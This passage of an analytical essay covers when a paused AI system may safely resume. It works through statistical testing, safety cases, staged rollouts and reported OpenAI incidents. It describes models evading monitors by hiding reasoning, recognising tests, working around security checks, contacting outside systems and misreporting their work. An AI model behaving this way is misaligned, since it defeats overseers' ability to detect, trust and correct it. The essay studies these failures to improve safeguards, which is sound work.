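Time still matters for some faults, because attackers need days or weeks to find a new jailbreak and a user may not notice a missing file until long after the session. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote guidance that recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for equipment at the two highest safety levels of an international standard. They also report that the standard's statistical annex, which contains its proposals for software, was controversial and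 under revision. A sensible AI rule could combine a required number of sessions with a short minimum period based on how long people take to discover and report a failure.

The sessions also have to be reasonably independent. Testers often write one prompt and then produce many variations of it, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur gives a standard correction, in which *n* sessions with *m* variations of each prompt, whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, are equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent sessions. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 sessions are equivalent to about 8,800, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. When a skilled attacker tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, those prompts aren't independent either, so Kaur counts them as one trial.

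The sessions must also resemble how the public will use the system. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A perfect score on such a set puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless someone can justify the link between the score and that rate. Kaur also notes that the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble attackers' prompts.

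Failed attempts are weaker evidence of safety when an agent can build on its earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures support the claim for only 10 attempts.

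The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, whereas one that keeps it needs only four in total. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴ in the first case and (*Bp*)⁴/24 in the second, which grows much faster with *B*. Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, which the 40 runs don't test. A developer restoring an agent that can save notes or files between sessions should therefore be wary of counting each session as a fresh trial.

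### When repeating a test adds nothing

Suppose a test wrongly clears an unsafe system 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, an unsafe system has about a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of passing four times in a row. But if the test misses the fault because of a blind spot, such as never including a folder with a shortcut, an unsafe system that passes once will pass every time, so its chance of passing all four times is still about 30%.

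Whether repeated tests make independent errors or share a blind spot can change the decision. Suppose the odds are even before testing, a safe system always passes, and an unsafe one passes a single test about 30% of the time. After four passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is less than 1% if the errors are independent, but still 23% if every test has the same blind spot.

Most tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a blind spot accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points and bad luck for the rest. Repeating the test four times almost eliminates the bad luck but leaves a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe system, and repeating it a hundred times would do no better.

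*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes may mean only that the procedure that generates the tests systematically misses the inputs that cause failures. More successes cannot rule this out, so the assessor needs a different kind of evidence. A few early failures can help, because they show that the test can produce failures and that its results need not all agree.

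A developer can look for this evidence by running the test on a system it knows to be unsafe. Kaur calls this a positive control and reports that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. After a pause, the developer already has an obvious control in the version that caused the trouble. If a new test doesn't catch that version, passing it is very little evidence that the repaired version is safe.

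The test must also let acceptable systems pass, or the developer learns nothing from its result. Kaur compares two attack campaigns that each succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time. The first succeeds against a safe model only 10% of the time, so a single failed campaign is strong evidence of safety. The second succeeds against a safe model 85% of the time, so even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the first.

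If a test catches the old version of the model, that shows only that the test can detect the old fault. To reduce the risk that every test misses some other fault, a developer needs tests that are likely to fail in different ways, such as tasks written by outside testers. Varying the tests enough is harder when the model recognises that it is being tested, because every test it recognises may then share the same error.

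### When should the count restart?

New model weights or a looser safeguard should restart the count of clean sessions, because the earlier sessions came from a different or better-protected system. A new tool or a new group of users should also restart it, even if the model hasn't changed.

It is less clear whether tightening a safeguard should restart the count. For a chatbot, a filter that only blocks more answers leaves the earlier record largely valid, because answers that were harmless before are either still harmless or blocked. An agent may respond to a block by trying another route, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did when it worked around a security check. A new block can therefore cause behaviour that the old record doesn't cover. For agents, the safer default is to restart the count unless the developer can show that the change rarely affects what the agent does, for example by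 rerunning a large sample of recent sessions and comparing the actions.

After a failure and a repair, keeping both the failure and the earlier successes in the record can be more conservative than restarting from zero, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how much testing software should undergo after a failure has interrupted an earlier test and engineers have removed the fault.

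For a target of 1 failure in 10,000 sessions, a fresh start always requires 30,000 more clean sessions. If the developer instead keeps the old record and assumes that the repair achieved nothing, it needs 47,000 sessions in total with only the one failure. An assistant that failed in its first 1,000 sessions would then need about 46,000 more, because an early failure suggests a high failure rate, while one that failed after 30,000 would need only 17,000 more. A cautious rule could require the larger of the numbers given by the two methods. Keeping the old successes is reasonable only if the repair is unlikely to have made anything worse, so it is a poor choice after retraining.

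If a company can restart its count of clean sessions after every failure, it can eventually reach the target by chance without fixing anything. Suppose an assistant loses files once in 10,000 sessions. At 2,000 sessions a day, it would reach 30,000 clean sessions in a row after about 95 days on average, even with no repairs. The company should therefore have to explain what it changed before starting each new count and publish how many counts it has started.

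### Failures nobody has seen

Replaying known failures, as OpenAI did before restoring its long-horizon model, cannot show that a system will not fail in new ways. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

Statisticians can still estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose testers examine 10,000 sessions and find 12 kinds of failure, 7 of which appeared only once. A method the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of sessions, which gives an estimated 7 in 10,000 chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, others have probably not turned up yet. The estimate would stay the same even if the system passed a replay of all 12 known failures.

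*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea into a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The developer chooses a confidence level and a tolerable probability of a new kind of failure. After each session, an algorithm updates an upper bound on that probability, and testing can stop when the bound falls below the tolerable probability. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks the bound. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler versions of Good's method.

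Their definition of "new" suits a decision to resume, because a developer can count a failure as new if its existing fixes would not have dealt with it. The bound therefore covers failures that a replay leaves out. It also assumes that the existing fixes work, so a developer would need both the bound and a replay. The basic version assumes that test sessions are random samples of real use, though Li and colleagues extend it to handle known differences between the two and an imperfect automatic judge of failures.

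Very rare failures are still hard to test for, because the public runs far more sessions than any tester. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict them from small tests. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even if none had appeared, and then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In their tests of the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that the larger set of queries resembles the smaller one, but a determined attacker would try to find queries unlike those tested.

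Another approach makes the failure common enough to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. But the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original, which is hard to achieve. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compared methods of producing such samples for behaviours that a small model showed between once in ten and once in 100,000 answers. They checked the methods against a billion labelled answers and found none that both took little compute and accurately reproduced the original model's behaviour.

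A clean record can therefore establish only so much. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Kaur estimates that a clean result from 100,000 independent trials cannot even halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the harm occurs less often than about once in 70,000 trials. A persistence requirement works much better for a coding assistant that sometimes loses files than for a model that might help someone make a weapon once in ten million conversations.

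Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by proving that some failures cannot happen. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if a proof covers everything except a share *w* of cases, the amount of testing falls by a factor of 1/*w*. Suppose a lock in the operating system makes it impossible for the coding assistant to delete files in 99 of every 100 sessions. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions lose files through deletion, the company needs to show only that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unlocked sessions do. That takes about 300 randomly chosen unlocked sessions without such a loss, instead of 30,000 sessions.

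## Should every condition have to be met before a pause is lifted?

A company usually has to show more than a low failure rate. Suppose its repaired assistant completes 30,000 sessions without a failure, but the monitor meant to catch any remaining faults misses half of them in a drill. Whether the good result can make up for the bad one depends on the rule for combining them. Conjunctive criteria rule this out because the company must meet every condition. A weighted score allows it if the total is high enough. With a safety case, the company argues that the evidence as a whole shows the system is acceptably safe, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the argument.

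Conditions that guard against different hazards should usually all be mandatory. A score works well for combining several tests of the same hazard, and a safety case is the best place to address hazards that the conditions don't cover.

### Five checks

Suppose a paused system must pass five checks, each of which passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If the checks make independent errors, 77% of safe systems pass all five (0.95⁵), but only 0.03% of unsafe ones do (0.2⁵). Nearly one safe system in four would stay paused, and with ten such checks, four in ten would.

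If the checks always fail together, as repeated runs of a single test can, the figures stay near 95% and 20%, and running all five gives the company no more evidence than running one. Even if a shared weakness lets only 2% of unsafe systems past every check, at least 2% will pass all five, about 60 times as many as if the checks were independent.

The simplest score gives the checks equal weight and sets a pass mark, such as four out of five. The last column of this table covers a system with a single fault that only one check can detect. That check passes the system 20% of the time, and the other four pass it as often as they would pass a safe system.

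| Rule, with independent checks | Safe systems that pass | Generally unsafe systems that pass | Systems with one fault that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 0.03% | 16% |
| At least four | 98% | 0.7% | 85% |
| At least three | 99.9% | 5.8% | 99% |

Requiring four out of five conditions is arguably better than requiring all five when the unsafe systems are generally unsafe, since it frees most of the safe systems that the stricter rule holds back and still stops more than 99% of the unsafe ones. It is nearly useless against a system with one serious fault. If five testers all look for wrongful deletions, it may be reasonable to let four of them outvote the fifth, but four clean tests for wrongful deletions don't show whether the assistant leaks passwords.

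### What a score can hide

Suppose a developer scores its monitoring, alignment and containment out of 100, averages them, and requires 80 to restart. Scores of 95, 95 and 55 average 81.7, so the developer may restart despite scoring only 55 on containment. It also has a reason to improve whichever score is easiest to raise, even if that safeguard had nothing to do with the pause. Unequal weights could reduce the problem, but someone would have to justify them, and there is no obvious way to weigh missed alerts against escapes from a sandbox.

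OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a real case in which a model's strengths did not offset its weaknesses. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hasn't said whether either regression alone would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether it required every condition to be met or made an overall judgement that led to the same decision.

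A developer can keep some of the flexibility of a score by setting a minimum for each safeguard. In the example above, a minimum of 70 would block the restart. Once every safeguard had reached 70, the developer could use the total to help decide how widely to restore access.

### Impossible, vague and missing conditions

If every condition must be met, a single condition that nobody can meet makes the pause permanent. A requirement that no jailbreak ever succeed would probably do this, and so might a condition that depends on someone who has no duty to act. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails approved by a third party. If no qualified third party agreed to review the guardrails, OpenAI could not end the halt by improving them.

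Some people would accept a permanent pause. In a post that thezvi quotes, Sean Heelan argued that OpenAI should resume reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of giving this guarantee is OpenAI's problem. In reply, thezvi said that some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be unbounded. This second position is easier to turn into a workable rule, but it requires a credible estimate of the worst case, which AI developers usually lack.

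A condition can also become harder to meet over time. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the first criterion in its proposed industry standard, and InfoCom reports that the company has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Later models might therefore miss a fixed monitorability threshold that today's models meet. The criterion could still be sound, since a model that nobody can monitor is a good candidate for a long pause.

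Vague conditions have the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. If a rule requires "additional red-teaming" without specifying what result would count as a failure, the developer can meet it by doing the red-teaming, whatever the result. A list of five conditions that includes one like this effectively has four. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks has the same problem. A reviewer could address this by treating a condition as failed until the developer has stated, before testing, what result would fail it.

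Finally, a system can meet every condition on a list that omits the relevant hazard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards" as research categories, which covered abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. The High and Critical thresholds did not apply to them. Fifteen months later, OpenAI paused its long-horizon model over behaviour that was closer to these two categories than to any it formally tracked. It could do so only because someone had the discretion to act on a problem outside the list.

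### Can OpenAI's three safeguards fail together?

In August, OpenAI said its approach relies on three reinforcing safeguards: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. If each failed to stop 10% of harmful actions and their failures were independent, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. But all three apply to the same model, and several things could weaken more than one at once.

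Alignment training can make monitoring less effective. OpenAI's monitors check a model's step-by-step reasoning, among other things. If the automated graders used in training also see that reasoning and penalise suspicious passages, the model may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. It would then look better aligned, and any misbehaviour would be harder to detect. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the graders, according to The Indian Express.

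A model that recognises tests could also behave well in an alignment test and then hold back when engineers ask it to break out of a sandbox. Both safeguards would then look better than they are for the same reason.

The safeguards also rely on some of the same people and software. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor watching each frontier training run is a model. If the monitor and the model in training learned from similar data, they may share blind spots. A model that escaped its sandbox might also be able to alter the records that investigators rely on, which is probably why OpenAI wants to keep those records in storage that nobody can overwrite.

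Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, is more optimistic about layered protection. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he says that a developer that controls all access to its model can combine safety training, filters and user monitoring to make it very secure, though not perfectly, against consistent misuse. This is plausible because the layers check different things. A filter may misread one request, but monitoring the user's behaviour over a month can still reveal the misuse. However, Casper was talking about people misusing a model. If the model itself is causing the problem, it can affect its own reasoning, test results and containment.

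The September incident at OpenAI provides some evidence for each view. The network controls failed, but the monitor still caught the model contacting an outside chatbot, according to The Insider. But staff then took hours to stop the run.

A developer could measure how often the monitor and the sandbox fail on the same action. Suppose engineers stage 1,000 harmful actions and test each safeguard separately on all of them. The monitor misses 100 and the sandbox fails to stop 50. If the errors were independent, about five actions would get past both (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05). If 40 do, the safeguards share a weakness, and the engineers have 40 examples to study. The result covers only the kinds of action the engineers thought to stage, so outsiders, or models from another developer, should write some of the test cases.

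Outside assessors have begun to examine part of this question. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company. It will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
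- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the third, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, the lack of recorded attempts would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't tried.

### What must OpenAI's safety case show?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It used "safe enough" to mean not posing unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

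OpenAI's September 2026 post applied the idea to frontier reinforcement-learning runs, so it concerns training rather than deployment. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account. Before starting or continuing a run, the training team must produce a documented argument that covers three safeguards:

- **Alignment training:** automated and manual reviews of the training data, repairs to tasks that reward cheating, and checks on whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
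- **Containment:** several layers of security around the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, continuous red-teaming, and tamper-proof records of what agents do.
- **Monitoring:** a system that reliably catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

A colleague from outside the run's training team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, and the team has to respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

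After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause experimentally, for example by removing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour persists. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, since it may have produced training data or graded other models. This would be a useful condition for any restart, because shutting down the faulty model does not remove what another model has learned from it.

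The proposal combines two of the three rules. It is conjunctive in that the team must cover all three safeguards and every senior reviewer must consent, but each reviewer decides by weighing an argument. This combination is sensible because it leaves room for evidence nobody anticipated without letting the team skip containment when its alignment results look good.

The post recommends that a run not proceed if test recognition exceeds a threshold, but gives no value for the threshold. Published accounts also don't specify what catch rate the monitor must reach, what red-teaming result would stop a run, or how to judge a case in which two safeguards are strong and the third is weak. The guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment, and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would formalise them.

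OpenAI has since put part of the proposal into practice. The Insider reported in November that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The engine that runs the model must get permission from a central service called Control Room before producing an answer. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until it works again. A job therefore can't continue merely because nobody objected, though a weak safety case could still be approved.

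### Criticism of safety cases

The developer writes the case, chooses the evidence and employs the people with the vetoes. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, accused the company of appearing to put performance and profit ahead of public safety through changes that would make abuse harder to detect. He called for mandatory independent audits. OpenAI's later promise of access for auditors and its agreements with outside assessors partly answer him, but the assessors cannot stop a run. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi praised the choice of assessors but complained that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

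thezvi's main worry about the September post was that it relies on enumerating risks. The required dissent is a partial answer, since its author can raise a hazard that the training team left out. A colleague who shares the team's assumptions may overlook the same hazard, however, so an outsider would be a better choice.

He also objected to giving vetoes only to senior managers, and wanted the board and technical staff to have them too. Each additional veto raises the chance that someone wrongly blocks a safe run. That risk seems worth accepting to give a veto to at least one person who doesn't answer to the executives, because three managers who face the same deadline are likely to make the same mistake.

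His most useful suggestion was to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. Attempts are more common than successful escapes, so counting them would reveal a bad tendency sooner. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have treated its long-horizon model's attempt to enter other employees' environments as minor just because it failed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, ties a safety case to a specific deployment context, so a case for training a model offline cannot justify releasing it. OpenAI's decision to limit its guidelines to training is therefore easier to defend than it looks, provided the company writes separate cases for internal use and release.

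A more general objection is that people can get around any written requirement. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October and argued that the industry's problems lie in its culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or laws. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agreed that determined people can game any rule, but said that rules, laws and culture all need attention. Even at a company with a poor culture, clear conditions make it easier for employees to recognise and report a breach.

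Thezvi thought OpenAI's full list would put the company "miles ahead of where we are today", but would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The standard is much easier to reach for a coding assistant that sometimes deletes files.

### Conditions for the coding assistant

A rule that allows no exceptions tempts people to reinterpret it, so it is safer to decide in advance which conditions can be waived. Whoever grants a waiver should not gain from an early restart. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report on OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, argues that the nonprofit that controls the company's safety decisions must answer for how quickly staff resumed training and testing after only partial repairs. To answer for a decision like that, a board needs to know which conditions its staff set aside.

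The following set is for the hypothetical assistant that deleted files outside its users' project folders. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Evidence | Who may waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The repair works on known faults | No wrongful deletion in a replay of every recorded case; the same replay catches the version suspended on 1 March | Nobody |
| Wrongful deletions are rare | None in 30,000 varied trial sessions | Nobody |
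| Users can recover deleted files | The operating system restores every file in 1,000 staged deletions, with the assistant's own check switched off | Nobody |
| Staff can stop the assistant | In an unannounced drill, staff notice a staged fault and suspend the assistant within 30 minutes | Nobody |
| Someone has looked for missing hazards | An outsider's written dissent, and an answer to each point that satisfies the reviewer | Nobody |
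| Engineers understand the fault | A tested explanation of why the assistant left the project folder | The outside reviewer, for 90 days at a time |
| The trial covers every operating system | At least 3,000 sessions on each | The head of safety, but only by excluding users of the untested system |
| Warnings seldom interrupt ordinary work | Needless warnings in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions | The head of safety and the outside reviewer together, for 30 days |

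The recovery condition matters because an assistant that completes 30,000 clean trial sessions could still delete about 30 people's files a day when the public runs 300,000 sessions a day. A thousand recovery tests without a failure would indicate that the recovery system fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. If deletions and recovery failures are independent, permanent losses would fall to roughly one every 11 days.

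There is good reason to expect the assistant's check and the recovery system to fail nearly independently. The check has to determine whether a file belongs to the project, and the shortcut caused it to get this wrong. The recovery system doesn't have to make that distinction, because it keeps a copy of every deleted file, wherever the file was. A monitor that identified project files the same way the check does would have missed the same deletion.

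The condition that engineers understand the fault can be waived because the 787 returned to service safely without a full explanation, relying on an enclosure that worked whatever the cause. The reviewer should grant this waiver only if the recovery system has passed its test, and the engineers should keep looking for the cause. The condition on needless warnings affects safety as well as convenience, because users who see too many warnings start to confirm them without reading, so the head of safety can't waive it alone.

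Before the assistant returns, the company publishes a record of every waiver, stating who granted it, the reason, the evidence accepted instead and the expiry date. If a mandatory condition cannot be met, the outside reviewer may replace it with another that guards against the same hazard, but must publish the replacement before the new test begins. Otherwise the company could look at its results and then ask for a condition that those results meet.

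Under these rules, the deletion of a volunteer's photographs on 27 March would still cause the trial to fail, even if the recovery system restored them within a minute.

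## How can the risk of resuming too early be limited?

A developer that has met every condition for lifting a pause may still be wrong about its safeguards. More work would usually reduce that risk, but each extra week tends to reduce it less than the one before, and delay has its own drawbacks. At some point the developer has to resume with some risk remaining. It can limit the damage by restoring access gradually and making it easy to pause again, and it can let someone else judge whether it is time to resume.

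### When is another week worth it?

Extending a pause by a week is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than the delay costs. Suppose inadequate safeguards would lead to $1 billion of harm, and each week of delay costs $6 million. Another week of repairs and testing is then worthwhile if it would lower the chance that the safeguards are inadequate by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the next week would lower that chance from 5% to 4%, it would remove $10 million of expected harm, so the developer should wait. If the week after that would lower it only from 4% to 3.7%, it would remove $3 million, so the developer should resume.

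Looking only one week ahead can be misleading. Suppose an outside test will finish in two weeks, and the developer expects it to reduce the chance of harm from 4% to 2%. Waiting two weeks costs $12 million and removes $20 million of expected harm, so it is the right choice even if the first week achieves little. But testing lowers the risk only if the developer would act on a bad result, so a company that intends to restart whatever the testers find would pay for the delay without reducing the risk.

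The calculation also goes wrong when the company making it would not pay for most of the harm. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, the fall from 5% to 4% is worth $1 million to it. The chance of harm would have to fall by 6 points to justify a week's delay that costs the company $6 million. Since the chance is only 5% to begin with, the company would restart at once. A company can also delay too long if it ignores what the pause costs others. If hospitals lose $10 million a week while the model is unavailable, the full cost of delay is $16 million a week, and even the first week is not worth it. A company that weighed the full harm against only its own $6 million would still delay.

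Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for this method. A company can compensate people for lost files and repair the fault, but it cannot reverse deaths, and a high cost of delay is a poor reason to risk killing people. The estimates are also too rough for the decision in the example, which depends on the difference between 1 point and 0.3 points. Developers probably cannot measure the adequacy of their safeguards that precisely. For catastrophic harm, a fixed limit on risk is safer because no saving can override it.

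### How long must a pause last under a fixed limit?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* answers this question for pauses in AI development, not deployment. In its model, a pause stops work on stronger AI while customers keep using the current system. A single developer divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Operating the current system and advancing to a stronger one both risk an irreversible loss of human control, and a pause removes only the second risk. Safety research reduces both risks, though some of the knowledge it produces may become obsolete as AI improves. The paper assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that someone can measure the monthly risk of losing control.

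Suppose the developer pauses at date *t*, moves its capability research into safety, and afterwards follows the same schedule it would have followed without the pause, only later. The shortest adequate pause, in months, is

*D*(*t*) = the maximum, over all later dates *u*, of ln(*λ*(*u*)/*c*) / (*m*(*t*) × *R*(*t*, *u*))

where:

- *u* is a date on the original schedule, from *t* until development is complete;
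- *λ*(*u*) is the hazard at that date if the developer never pauses;
- *c* is the ceiling, the highest hazard allowed;
- *m*(*t*) is the safety knowledge gained in each month of the pause, on a scale where gaining ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the hazard;
- *R*(*t*, *u*) is the share of that knowledge that still works on the model of date *u*.

A pause of *D* months multiplies the hazard at date *u* by e^(−*mRD*). The formula gives the shortest pause that keeps the hazard at or below the ceiling on every later date. If the hazard would not exceed the ceiling even without a pause, *D* is zero.

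In the paper's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end, well above the ceiling of 0.0492. If the developer pauses at the start, *m* is about 0.186 and none of the knowledge becomes obsolete, so the pause must last ln(1.20/0.0492)/0.186, or about 17.2 months. But a rival catches up in about 12 months, so no pause of this kind can both meet the hazard ceiling and end before the developer loses its lead.

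A pause can also start too late. In the scenario, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months without a pause, and a pause that starts later cannot undo that. After about 16.7 months, pausing would increase the total risk, because the current model is by then so dangerous that each month of operating it adds more risk than safety research removes. This last result does not apply to a deployment pause that takes the model out of use.

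A developer can meet both limits by changing what it does after the restart. It first puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months. It then resumes development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keeps the rest on safety. An eighth is enough to maintain the original pace because the developer's total computing power has grown. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and the paper estimates that they would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

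The paper uses its figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, to illustrate one group's judgements, not as estimates. It also treats the rival as a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up or pause too. Its reasoning about timing is more useful for deployment than its numbers. A system that is safe enough on the day it returns may not be once it has more users and new tools, so a reviewer should judge how safe it would be at the riskiest point the company has planned.

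### Pressure to restart

Even a short pause can leave a developer behind its competitors, and it may now fall behind faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a rival makes as much progress during an 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September, as it used to make in about three weeks. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Besides resuming early, a developer under pressure to keep up could relax its safeguards, if its framework allows that in response to a competitor.

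Investors add to this pressure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported in November that Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason not to announce that its main product is unavailable. Anthropic still postponed its next training run that month, so the pressure can be resisted, but postponing a future model costs much less immediate revenue than withdrawing a current one.

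California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and alleged that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet.

Customers who have built products on a model want it back too, often for good reasons. The longer a pause lasts, the more legitimate uses it blocks, and some of these are defensive. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI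 told them about the flaw.

A pause that banned even OpenAI's sealed tests would have left the flaw in place longer. The same skill would also be valuable to an attacker, so this example supports continuing sealed defensive work during a pause, but not restoring public access sooner.

A long pause may also make a company reluctant to pause again, and the prospect of one can discourage a first pause. Making a pause narrower or its end more predictable therefore saves money now and helps protect users from the next failure.

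### Returning in stages

A staged return lets a developer gather evidence from real use without exposing everyone. In the billion-dollar example, a further week of internal testing lowered the chance of inadequate safeguards only from 4% to 3.7%. If the developer instead restores access to 1% of users for that week, and harm is proportional to the number of users, the expected harm is about $0.4 million. The delay still costs nearly $6 million, because 99% of users are waiting. But if real use exposes half the remaining faults, the chance of inadequate safeguards falls from 4% to about 2%, which removes about $20 million of expected harm.

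Starting small matters most when people are slow to notice a failure. Suppose the coding assistant wrongly deletes files once in 30,000 sessions, and a user typically takes three days to notice. At 300,000 sessions a day, about 30 people lose files before anyone reports the first loss. At 1% of that use, the expected number in that time is 0.3.

Limiting the number of users does little to reduce the risk when a single user, or the model itself, could cause all of the harm. The first 1% of users might include someone looking for help with a weapon. The developer then has to limit who can use the model, which tools it can use, and how long it can act without a person's approval. The following plan for the coding assistant starts after its trial with volunteers. The numbers are illustrative.

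| Stage | Users | Tools | Autonomy | Clean sessions before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Files only | User approves every command | 30,000 (10 days) |
| 2 | 1% | Files only | Works alone | 30,000 (10 days) |
| 3 | 10% | Files only | Works alone | 300,000 (10 days) |
| 4 | 10% | Files and internet | Works alone | 300,000 (10 days) |
| 5 | Everyone | Files and internet | Works alone | Monitoring continues |

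Each stage relaxes one limit, so if the assistant starts to fail, engineers have a good idea where to look. Sessions without wrongful deletions in stage 1 are weak evidence that stage 2 will be safe, because users may have refused the commands that would have deleted their files. The company can learn more from stage 1 by counting every wrongful deletion the assistant proposed, including those the user stopped.

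Outside testing should continue through the stages, since testers may need time with the finished product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from an ordinary release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on the web for its users, and later found two new security flaws while testing the released version. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, then worked out how they could.

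This plan takes 40 days in addition to the trial, and some customers will leave. A company could shorten the stages if users can easily undo the damage a fault causes. It should be more reluctant to shorten them for a model that can reach other people's computers.

### Deciding in advance when to pause again

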